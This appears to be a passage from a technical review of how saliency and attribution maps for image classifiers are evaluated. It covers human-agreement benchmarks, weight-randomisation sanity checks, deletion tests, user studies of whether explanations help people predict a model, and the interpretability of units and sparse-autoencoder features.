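Muzellec and colleagues consider the object-only images a bad explanation because, although people recognised them easily, their results did not match those on the complete photographs. The mismatch suggests that the background affects which photographs people find hard. But the lowest consistency for the SmoothGrad images, 0.40, is almost the same as the 0.38 for the object-only images, so SmoothGrad's advantage over showing the object alone depends on how many pixels remain visible.

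People were more accurate with SmoothGrad images than with Bubbles at all six percentages tested (one-sided $p = 0.016$). The test treats each percentage as one observation, so six differences in the same direction give $p = 1/2^6$ regardless of their size. The difference in consistency was not statistically significant (one-sided $p = 0.07$). The results support the claim that SmoothGrad images can match Bubbles, but they are too weak to show that SmoothGrad images are more consistent with normal recognition.

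The comparison with Bubbles has other weaknesses:

- Bubbles reveals smooth regions, while an explanation-masked image can show pixels scattered over the whole object. At the same percentage, the scattered pixels may give a better impression of the overall shape. The deconvolution images partly control for this, since they also select individual pixels, but a set of randomly scattered pixels or strong edges would have been a clearer control.
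- The Bubbles maps relied on 50 random masks per photograph. Showing each mask to more people makes the accuracy for that mask more precise, but it doesn't add new combinations of regions. A better Bubbles map might have been harder to match.
- The 56 people completed 8,640 trials with explanation-masked images, or about 154 each, using only 40 photographs. On average, each person must have seen some version of each photograph about four times, and a fuller version could have helped with a sparser one. Participants in the Bubbles runs averaged fewer than two trials per photograph.

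The results for deconvolution agree with the ranking from networks. As pixels disappeared, people's accuracy fell more steeply with deconvolution than with SmoothGrad, and deconvolution's consistency with the complete photographs also fell quickly. However, Muzellec and colleagues showed people only these two of the 12 methods, using maps from a single network. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would rank integrated gradients above guided backpropagation, for example, or whether SmoothGrad would still come first if all 12 were tested.

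### Replacing the human trials with a network

Muzellec and colleagues hope to avoid most human trials. Making and testing the Bubbles images took about 46,000 trials, whereas their alternative needs about 4,000 with complete photographs. It gives the masked images to ConvNeXt and correlates the network's accuracies on these with human accuracies on the complete photographs.

This correlation was not significantly different from the human result with Bubbles ($p = 0.684$). A test with six pairs of values can easily miss a difference, so this isn't proof that the two methods are equivalent. The paper also reports that ConvNeXt's masked accuracies matched people better with SmoothGrad than with deconvolution ($t(5) = 1.888$, $p = 0.009$). But a $t$ of 1.888 with five degrees of freedom corresponds to a one-sided $p$ of about 0.06, so either the statistic or the probability is wrong.

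Two macaques performed the same recognition task, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels matched them best. When the researchers masked the network's input, its accuracies agreed better with the monkeys' if the masks came from SmoothGrad ($p = 0.019$). With SmoothGrad masks, the network's internal activity also better predicted the activity of nerve cells in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex ($p = 0.017$).

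But the monkeys saw only the complete photographs, so the experiment tests whether the network still resembles them when its own input is masked. It doesn't test whether the monkeys use the pixels the masks leave visible. The network already resembled the monkeys before masking, so a mask that disturbs its processing less should preserve more of that resemblance. Deconvolution masks lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy more than SmoothGrad masks did, so they may have been more disruptive here too. To find out which parts of the photographs the monkeys need, the researchers would have to show them the masked images.

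### Outlines and gaze as benchmarks

Human annotations are an easier standard to apply, because researchers can collect them once and compare any number of attribution maps with them. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to use a stylus on 100 ImageNet photographs to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which it would be unrecognisable.

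Mohseni and Ragan used the outlines to test LIME, which hides random combinations of image patches and fits a weighted sum to the changes in the network's output. Its precision was 0.39, meaning that people had also marked 39 percent of the area LIME marked. Its recall was 0.58, meaning that LIME marked 58 percent of the area people had marked. LIME therefore marked about one and a half times as much area as people did.

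Mohseni and Ragan attribute the low precision to irrelevant regions in LIME's maps, such as patches outside a cat. The people drawing the outlines considered these regions irrelevant, but the network may have used them. The outlines may also miss some of what affects human recognition, since object-only images had low consistency in the later experiment. Mohseni and Ragan tested only one method, so their benchmark can't be used to rank methods.

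Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, used gaze instead of outlines as their standard. They showed 62 people 160 photographs with category labels and asked them to type why each label fitted. A pilot experiment had found that people looked at fewer, more concentrated areas when explaining a label than when simply looking at a picture. In the main experiment, two data scientists rated the explanations higher when they came from people whose gaze covered more of the features, so Yang and colleagues used only that group's gaze.

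They then trained a network to predict the gaze maps from a photograph and its label. Its predictions for photographs left out of the training had an average correlation of 0.88 with the recorded gaze. They used its predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs to score three attribution methods on ResNet-50. The score was the average absolute difference per pixel between the predicted gaze map and the attribution map, so a lower score is better.

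| Method | Average difference from predicted gaze |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.89 |

The comparison used predicted gaze maps for the 1,000 photographs rather than recorded human gaze. The gaze data covered 20 categories and the ImageNet photographs covered 1,000, so the correlation of 0.88 may not hold there. The predicted maps were also smooth and tended to mark the centre of the picture, which could favour methods that produce smooth maps, such as RISE.

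### Why the winners differ

Guided backpropagation is the only method that all three rankings include. The family of methods it belongs to ranked first in Langlois and colleagues' study, while guided backpropagation itself ranked fifth of 12 in Muzellec and colleagues' comparison between networks and last of three in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

| Study | Standard of comparison | Best | Worst |
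|---|---|---|---|
| Langlois and colleagues | Component shared by six human maps | Guided backpropagation with noise averaging | Grad-CAM family |
| Muzellec and colleagues, networks | Another network's accuracy on masked images | SmoothGrad | Deconvolution |
| Yang and colleagues | Predicted gaze during explanation | RISE | Guided backpropagation |

Much of the difference between the first and last rows probably comes from how the studies handled graininess. Langlois and colleagues blurred each method's maps to suit the human data, which removes the main visible difference between guided backpropagation and a human map. Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this. Without blurring, a thin line around a goldfish differs from a smooth patch over it at most pixels, even though both mark the same fish.

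The choice of score alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the human map has values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 in four regions. One attribution map has values of 0.1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and another has 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The first attribution map has the human pattern at a tenth of the strength, so its correlation with the human map is 1, compared with 0.64 for the second. But its average absolute difference from the human map is 0.34, which is worse than the second's 0.25.

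The studies also give people different tasks. Someone explaining why a picture shows a goldfish may look at the fins and the colour, while someone free to look anywhere may look at a face in the background. A method can match one of these patterns better than the other without describing the network any better. Muzellec and colleagues' ranking of 12 methods comes from pairs of networks, so it doesn't measure agreement with people.

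The ranking in the comparison between networks doesn't support a general recommendation to average over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad and noise-averaged guided backpropagation do. Averaging moved the plain gradient from seventh place to first, but it lowered the rank of input times gradient and left deconvolution near the bottom.

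## Does agreement with people show that an explanation is true of the model?

A ranking of attribution methods by human agreement shows which method to trust only if the maps that agree with people are also faithful to the model. Agreement depends on whether the model relies on the same parts of the image as people do and whether the map correctly identifies the parts the model relies on, and both are unknown. Fresz and colleagues describe the same difficulty in tests without human data, where a low score can come from a good model with a poor attribution method or from a poor model with a good one. They therefore interpret the score together with the model's accuracy. Accuracy helps less in comparisons with people, because a model can be accurate while relying on things that people ignore.

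### The four combinations

An invented example uses a photograph of a cow in a meadow, divided into the cow's head, its body, the grass and the sky. The human importance map gives these regions 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. One model relies on the regions exactly as people do. Another has learned that cows usually stand on grass, and its true importance values are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 because the sharpest edges belong to the cow.

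| Model relies on | Map | Correlation with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | Faithful | 1.00 |
| Cow | Edge detector | 0.98 |
| Grass | Faithful | −0.54 |
| Grass | Edge detector | 0.98 |

The faithful map of the grass model scores worst, although it is the one that would show a user the model's mistake. Anyone who chose the method that agrees best with people for that model would choose the edge detector.

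Not every unfaithful map looks like a set of edges. Random speckle would rarely agree with people, so the value of agreement as evidence depends on what kind of unfaithful map we need to rule out. Let $h$ be the probability that the model relies on the same regions as people. Suppose a faithful map agrees with people 90 percent of the time if the model does so and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. Then

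$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{faithful}) = 0.9\,h + 0.1\,(1 - h)$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the map is faithful, given the result of the comparison and an even chance beforehand. The table uses assumed rates of agreement with people of 5 percent for random speckle and 80 percent for an edge map.

| $h$ | Unfaithful alternative | Probability that a map that agrees is faithful |
|---|---|---|
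| 0.5 | Random speckle | 91% |
| 0.5 | Edge map | 38% |
| 0.9 | Random speckle | 94% |
| 0.9 | Edge map | 51% |

With these numbers, agreement with people strongly favors a true explanation over speckle. It is almost no help in telling a true explanation from an edge map, even when the model is probably human-like, and it slightly favors the edge map when $h$ is 0.5.

### Replacing the learned weights

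Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

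Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as layers were randomised, but guided backpropagation maps did not, in any of the networks or data sets, however much of the network was random. With input times gradient and integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, even though the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone judging by eye could therefore have missed the change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports that every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

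In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network had learned no real connection between images and labels. Its guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still gave positive values to most of the digit.

Guided backpropagation and its variants also produced the maps most similar to the output of an edge detector. A very small network shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. Take a line of pixels and one filter with the arbitrary weights 1, −2 and 2, followed by a ReLU:

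$$S(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x_{i-1} - 2x_i + 2x_{i+1})$$

Suppose the brightness drops from 0.9 to 0.2 at one point. At the last light pixel, the filter's output is 0.9 − 1.8 + 0.4 = −0.5, so the ReLU is off there and on everywhere else. The gradient of the score is 1 at every pixel except the three around the edge, where it is 0, 3 and −1. The map marks the edge because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there. This example uses the plain gradient, which passed the test in real networks, so it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation failed. Adebayo and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

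Guided backpropagation also produced the maps that best matched human behaviour in the study by Langlois and colleagues. If the map stays the same when the network loses everything it has learned, an untrained network should match people about as well, so the match can't be evidence of what the trained network uses. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and Langlois and colleagues obtained their best result with AlexNet, which Adebayo and colleagues did not randomise.

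### Is the randomisation test fair?

A saliency map can also stay the same when a network's weights are randomised without the explanation method being at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may therefore respond to the digit, and the correct map for the trained network marks it too. The similarity then comes from the task. Many ImageNet photographs raise the same problem, since they show one centred object.

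Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they combined a photograph from one group of five categories, such as espresso, with a photograph from another group, such as baboon. The correct label was always the first photograph's category. They trained a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77 percent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same result.

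The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it contradicts the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training. It can also be reconciled with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that the method produced nearly the same map for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Their network needed to recognise both animals, while the espresso network had been trained to disregard baboons. Guided backpropagation may show that a network has stopped responding to something without showing which of several recognised objects supports a particular label.

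Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common score for the similarity of two maps, SSIM, compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have an expected covariance of 0. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.001$, the factor is then about 0.01, which counts as an almost perfect result because the test rewards low similarity. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would win. Noisy gradient maps get part of the same advantage.

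A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, so the map should leave the lake unmarked. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove this for one neuron with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs. If every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger in at most about 3 percent of cases. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers preserve still more. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the originals.

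These arguments are strongest for partial randomisation. They don't explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when every layer was random, since no trained lower layers were left to preserve anything. Binder and colleagues accept the test for checking whether randomisation has any effect, but not for ranking methods that pass.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights greatly changed its model's maps, and took this to suggest that the maps show what the model sees. A program that prints noise would also pass. A faithful map of a trained network must depend on the weights, but a map can depend on them without being faithful.

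### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is a task in which the experimenter knows where the evidence is. Fresz and colleagues arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, two from a target category and two from other categories, and assumed that the evidence for the target lay in its own photographs. One of their scores is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two photographs. A map that marks the meadow around a cow can do well in this test, as it should if the network relies on the meadow. But the score is easy to exploit, because a map that puts all its attribution on a single pixel of a target photograph would get a perfect score.

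The assumption can also fail. When a grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may support the label of the other, and a map that marks both dogs may be right. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this ambiguity in a test called DiFull. They passed each photograph through the network separately and gave each its own classifier, so that nothing outside a photograph could affect its score. Any attribution to the other three is then certainly wrong. The score for photograph $i$ is its share of the positive attribution $A^+$:

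$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. Two of the four photographs showed the same category, which made it possible to detect methods that mark everything resembling the target.

Guided backpropagation, the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients were all nearly perfect. Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last convolutional layer, marked both photographs of the repeated category. It averages the gradient over the whole grid, so a feature map that matters in one photograph gets a positive weight everywhere, and the same feature is also highlighted in the other photograph. RISE did poorly because its random masks often covered relevant and irrelevant places together. Yet RISE had come closest to the predicted human gaze in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

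| Method | Map when all weights are random | DiFull | Average correlation with people, from Langlois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Unchanged | Nearly perfect | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Marks both copies | 0.27 |

The human figures are averages for the two families of methods. The other two columns conflict because DiFull tests whether a map is consistent with the network's connections, while randomisation tests whether the map depends on what the network learned. The gradient at a disconnected photograph is 0 whatever the weights are, so the backpropagation methods would pass DiFull even with an untrained network.

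Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't test attributions within the target photograph. It can show that a map marks the wrong dog, but not whether the network used the right dog's ears or the grass beside it. Comparisons with human importance maps usually concern attributions within a photograph.

Planted features test more directly whether an explanation is true of the model. In another task, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each to 99 percent accuracy. Because the digit gives no information about the shape, the first network must have relied on the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label. Here the experimenter knows what the model uses, so the only unknown is whether the explanation shows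 it. But a method that can tell a digit from a circle may still fail at finer distinctions, such as telling an ear from an eye.

### Deleting what the map marks

Deletion tests start with ordinary photographs and remove the regions an attribution map ranks highest. Binder and colleagues ran such a test on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They took the 30 regions with the highest average attribution, each 15 × 15 pixels in one version, and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy. In a 224-pixel image, 30 such regions cover about 13 percent of the area if they don't overlap.

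Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, which is the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did too.

Deletion can lower the score just by making the image look strange. Blurring patches instead reduces this problem, since it keeps the local colours and leaves no grey squares with sharp borders. But it also changes what the test measures, because blurring hardly affects a smooth patch of sky and destroys most of the information in a patch full of edges. A map that marks dense edges may therefore do well whether or not it reflects the network, which would favour guided backpropagation. The comparison included only attribution methods, so it can't show how well an edge detector would have done.

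Binder and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the deleted parts of the image with something different could change how the methods rank. They still prefer deletion to randomisation because it examines the trained network that people will use. Neither test uses human data, and each has its own bias, since deletion makes the image implausible and randomisation makes the model implausible. A method that does well in both tests therefore has better support than one that does well in only one.

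### Good predictions, conflicting explanations

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, provide evidence that a model can behave like people without using the same information, so a faithful map of the model may not resemble theirs. They used 25 participants' average ratings of how authentic 1,367 AI-generated images looked. They took six networks already trained on other images, left their weights unchanged, and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated this training ten times per network, with different starting values and divisions of the images.

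The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.50 to 0.63 on new images, and the best networks reached nearly 80 percent of the noise ceiling of 0.82. Re Depaolini and Hasson then made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method that covers squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels around every pixel.

| Network | Correlation with ratings | After removing image quality | Grad-CAM agreement between training runs |
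|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The third column shows how well each network predicted authenticity ratings after the researchers statistically removed what those ratings share with ratings of image quality. The two kinds of rating correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict one by tracking the other. The VGG networks apparently predicted authenticity by tracking quality. EfficientNetB3 predicted authenticity slightly less well, but it did detect something specific to authenticity.

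Maps from the same network were similar across training runs, but the runs shared all the weights below the small added network, so some similarity was to be expected. Maps from different networks agreed much less. Grad-CAM's correlations between networks were low to moderate, and LIME's were mostly low. The masking maps' average correlations were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

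These disagreements don't show that the maps are unfaithful, because different networks may really use different cues. Suppose two cues, $c_1$ and $c_2$, always have the same value in the test images. Every model of the form

$$S = a\,c_1 + (1 - a)\,c_2$$

then gives the same answers, whatever the value of $a$ between 0 and 1. A faithful map would give all the credit to the first cue if $a = 1$ and none if $a = 0$. Behaviour on these images can't identify $a$, and so it can't identify the correct map.

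Part of the disagreement probably comes from the attribution methods. Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions, which raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73. For this combined model, the maps from LIME and the masking method correlated with each other at only about 0.5 to 0.6, although both methods explained the same predictions. The masking maps compared between networks also had very fine detail and each came from a single training run, so noise may have lowered their correlations.

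Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that maps from models that predict people well are weak evidence about how people make their judgments. Good prediction also can't validate any one of the maps if six models can predict people about equally well with six different maps. The experiment had no human importance map for comparison, so it leaves open which network, if any, relied on the same cues as the participants.

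### When agreement does count as evidence

For some images, the masking maps of different networks correlated above 0.5, which is higher than the average agreement. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, maps were also more consistent across training runs when people had rated the image as more authentic, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.25. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, so the maps evidently contain some information about how a network responds to an image.

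Human agreement is stronger evidence when the behaviour matches in more detail. Many different strategies can produce the same average rating or overall accuracy. A model that does poorly on the same individual photographs as people do, and makes the same mistakes on them, has fewer ways to do so without using similar information. An image-by-image match therefore raises $h$ in the earlier calculation.

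Masking adds a prediction that can fail. If a map marks what the network uses, and the network works like people, keeping the marked pixels should preserve people's recognition better than keeping others. The masked photographs that are hard for the network should also be hard for people. Muzellec and colleagues found a result of this kind: people recognised objects better from SmoothGrad pixels than from deconvolution pixels, as expected from the comparison between networks. If $h$ is 0.9 and an unfaithful map would pass such a test 20 percent of the time, passing raises the probability that a map is faithful from 50 percent to about 80 percent.

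That conclusion needs four assumptions:

- The network and people behave alike because they use the same information, rather than different cues that happen to occur together. The overlap between authenticity and image quality shows how easily this can fail. Photographs in which the cues conflict provide a better test than photographs in which they agree.
- An unfaithful map would probably have failed. If an edge detector would have chosen equally recognisable pixels, the 20 percent in the calculation is far too low.
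- Masking affects people and the network in similar ways. A network may fail because it has never seen an object surrounded by grey, while people fail because the shape is no longer visible.
- The pixels that support recognition in a masked picture are also the ones that matter in the complete one. If a dog's head and its body are each enough for recognition, a map of the head will pass with people even when the network relied on the body.

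## Do psychophysical tests show that explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still not help the person who reads it. Experimenters test whether explanations help by showing people explanations of a model's answers and measuring how well they can then do a task, such as predicting the model's answers to new pictures. In the masked-image tests, by contrast, people only had to recognise objects, which required no knowledge of the model.

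### Learning to predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods this way. Participants learned about a model from 15 pictures, in three sessions of five. They saw the model's answer for each picture and, in most groups, an attribution map. After each session, they predicted the model's answers to seven new pictures, shown without maps. Maps at this stage could have given the answers away. For example, a method that marked the left half of every "wolf" and the right half of every "husky" would let people score perfectly without learning how the model works.

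One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of the conspicuous parts of the picture, which a program made without using the model. If any map made people more attentive, these maps should have helped too. Of the 1,150 people who took part, 723 passed the checks and entered the analysis, about 30 for each group in each task.

The usefulness of a method after $K$ training pictures is a ratio:

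$$U_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

In one task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right on 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent of the test pictures in the three sessions. People without maps were right on 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent. The ratios of the first group's accuracy to the second's were 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the overall score was 1.34.

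That task used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The model was wrong on half the pictures, so being able to tell the animals apart did not help people predict its answers. In another task, a model classified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by outline. The last task used a standard ResNet-50 and two species it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. An asterisk marks results significantly better than training without maps.

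| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous parts (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks. Grad-CAM was clearly the best for revealing the background bias, probably because a coarse map is enough to mark snow. The ranking of the methods is much less certain in the leaves task, where a score of 1.11 was significant but 1.10 was not.

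No method helped with the foxes. Each group gave about 630 test answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, or more if some participants were consistently better than others. The experiment could have missed a 5-point benefit, but not one as large as the 21-point benefit from Grad-CAM in the husky task.

There is only weak evidence that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Colin and colleagues suggest this because the control maps lowered accuracy, but the differences were small, and in the leaf task the control group did slightly better than people without maps.

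### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues also scored each method with the deletion test, but the scores hardly predicted usefulness. If anything, the relation was negative, since some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves scored among the best. The scores also didn't explain the failure with foxes, where the maps were no less faithful by this measure.

Faithfulness may still matter, because each task compares only six methods and deletion measures faithfulness imperfectly. The control maps, which had no connection with the model, produced no clear benefit in any task, so a map probably has to reflect the model to some extent to be helpful. Among maps that do, a better deletion score doesn't make a map more helpful.

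Simplicity was a possible alternative explanation. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from how much JPEG compression shrank it. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

The similarity between the marked regions of the two categories, measured by LPIPS, was a better predictor of how useful the maps were. The maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and they looked very similar for the foxes. As with the cat with elephant skin, a map that marks the ears of both species doesn't show people which property of the ears matters to the model. This plausibly explains the failure, but the correlation depends heavily on differences between three tasks that also used different models and pictures. A stronger test would keep the model the same and vary only the similarity of the categories.

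### Recognising the pieces that a map selects

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked whether people and a network could recognise a scene from the same small pieces. They blacked out all but 5 percent of each photograph. In two conditions, the visible part came from Grad-CAM or XRAI maps of a ResNet-152 trained to classify scenes. XRAI divides a picture into regions of similar appearance and ranks them by their integrated gradients. In the other two conditions, the visible part came from where 25 earlier participants had looked or from outlines they had drawn around the most relevant area.

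Participants read a label, such as "desert", and decided as quickly as possible whether the piece matched it. In the first experiment, a wrong label could name any other category, so people could reject "lighthouse" for a dark square without recognising the square as a computer screen. In the second experiment, with 24 new participants, a wrong label always named the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert.

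The table gives people's errors in the second experiment and the share of pictures for which the network's top five categories, out of 365, included the right one.

| Pictures | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills: human errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Offices and dining rooms: human errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Deserts and wheat fields: human errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
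| Lighthouses and windmills: network correct | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Offices and dining rooms: network correct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deserts and wheat fields: network correct | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

XRAI worked better for people than Grad-CAM on objects and much worse on rooms. The difference for landscapes was not statistically significant. Grad-CAM often marked the base of a lighthouse and left out the more recognisable top. In dining rooms it tended to select the dishes on the table, whereas XRAI selected windows or table legs, which could belong to many rooms. In a third experiment, 32 people rated how well each piece showed its category, and their ratings followed the same pattern.

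The reversal is good evidence that a single ranking of attribution methods can mislead. It is less certain that the reversal applies to objects and rooms in general, because each kind of picture included only two categories, with ten photographs per category.

Like people, the network did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM for objects, and worse for landscapes. But for landscapes, it recognised only three of 20 pictures with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. The network's results differed from people's for the pieces that people had selected. People did about equally well with gaze and drawings, while the network recognised far more objects from drawings. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered patches in the gaze images made the objects harder for the network to recognise.

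The network recognised objects better from regions drawn by people than from the regions that either attribution method had marked as most important to the network. The methods may have missed some of the evidence, or the black surroundings may interfere less with recognition when the visible region is compact.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether attribution maps are useful, because it had no condition without an explanation. People would have made fewer errors with the complete photographs than with any of the pieces. The results show how recognisable the selected regions are, which is only one requirement for a useful map.

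### How the drawing changes the reading

Colin and colleagues showed people whole attribution maps, while Müller and colleagues cut out the highest-ranked part. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* that such choices can change what people conclude. They drew Grad-CAM maps as masks that showed only pixels above a threshold, as contour lines, or as coloured heatmaps. Ninety people took part, 30 for each style.

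In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map, all in the same style but with different settings, such as the threshold of the mask. The participant selected every version that captured the object in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues compared the number selected with the overlap between the map and the object:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both the map and the object}}{\text{area in either}}$$

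Increasing overlap by 0.2 raised the average number selected by about 1.7 for contours and 1.6 for heatmaps, but only 0.9 for masks. Heatmaps and contours show which areas have weaker attribution, and people apparently disregarded those areas. Masks don't distinguish them from the other visible areas.

People were also more tolerant of a map that spread beyond the object than of one that missed part of it. They selected an average of 3.6 of the nine versions in the first case and 2.4 in the second. They tolerated spread most in contours and heatmaps. They gave fewer positive answers to maps with complicated attribution patterns, especially when the maps extended beyond the object.

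The task asked whether a map fitted an object, but a model may have used the background, so more positive answers don't mean that people understood the model better. Someone who disregards the weaker colours around a husky could miss the model's use of snow, although the earlier husky experiment shows that people can learn about such a bias from several examples. When two studies draw their maps differently, a difference in human performance may come from the drawing style as well as the attribution method.

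### Can people understand a network's internal features?

An attribution map usually explains one answer, but people can also study the parts of a network that contribute to many answers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units in nine models. In a convolutional network, a unit is one of a layer's feature maps, and a picture activates it strongly when it produces high values in that map.

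Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. The example pictures were either photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Thirty people judged each unit.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine models. The models had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither more parameters nor more training images made the units easier to understand. The newest designs did no better than GoogLeNet, the oldest model tested. Models whose answers were more like people's had no advantage either. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model for which Zimmermann and colleagues tested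 both.

The 80 percent accuracy is too favourable, because the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even when the photographs were only slightly less extreme, around the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People could evidently recognise what activates a unit most without understanding its more ordinary responses.

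### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this test. A person can choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to, by rejecting the one that resembles the weakly activating examples. To measure this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should have contained almost no useful information. People were still right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

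The original scores were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 and about 26 percentage points, and conclude that the order of the two models reverses. The reversal depends on correcting by subtraction, because ResNet-50 had less room to improve above its baseline (40 points, compared with 46.4). Dividing each gain by the available room gives 0.575 and 0.569, which are practically equal. The control therefore casts doubt on the original difference but does not show that the transformer is easier to interpret.

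### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues used two other tasks instead of the forced choice, and features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The aim is for each feature to have one meaning. For most models, the set contained 7,680 features.

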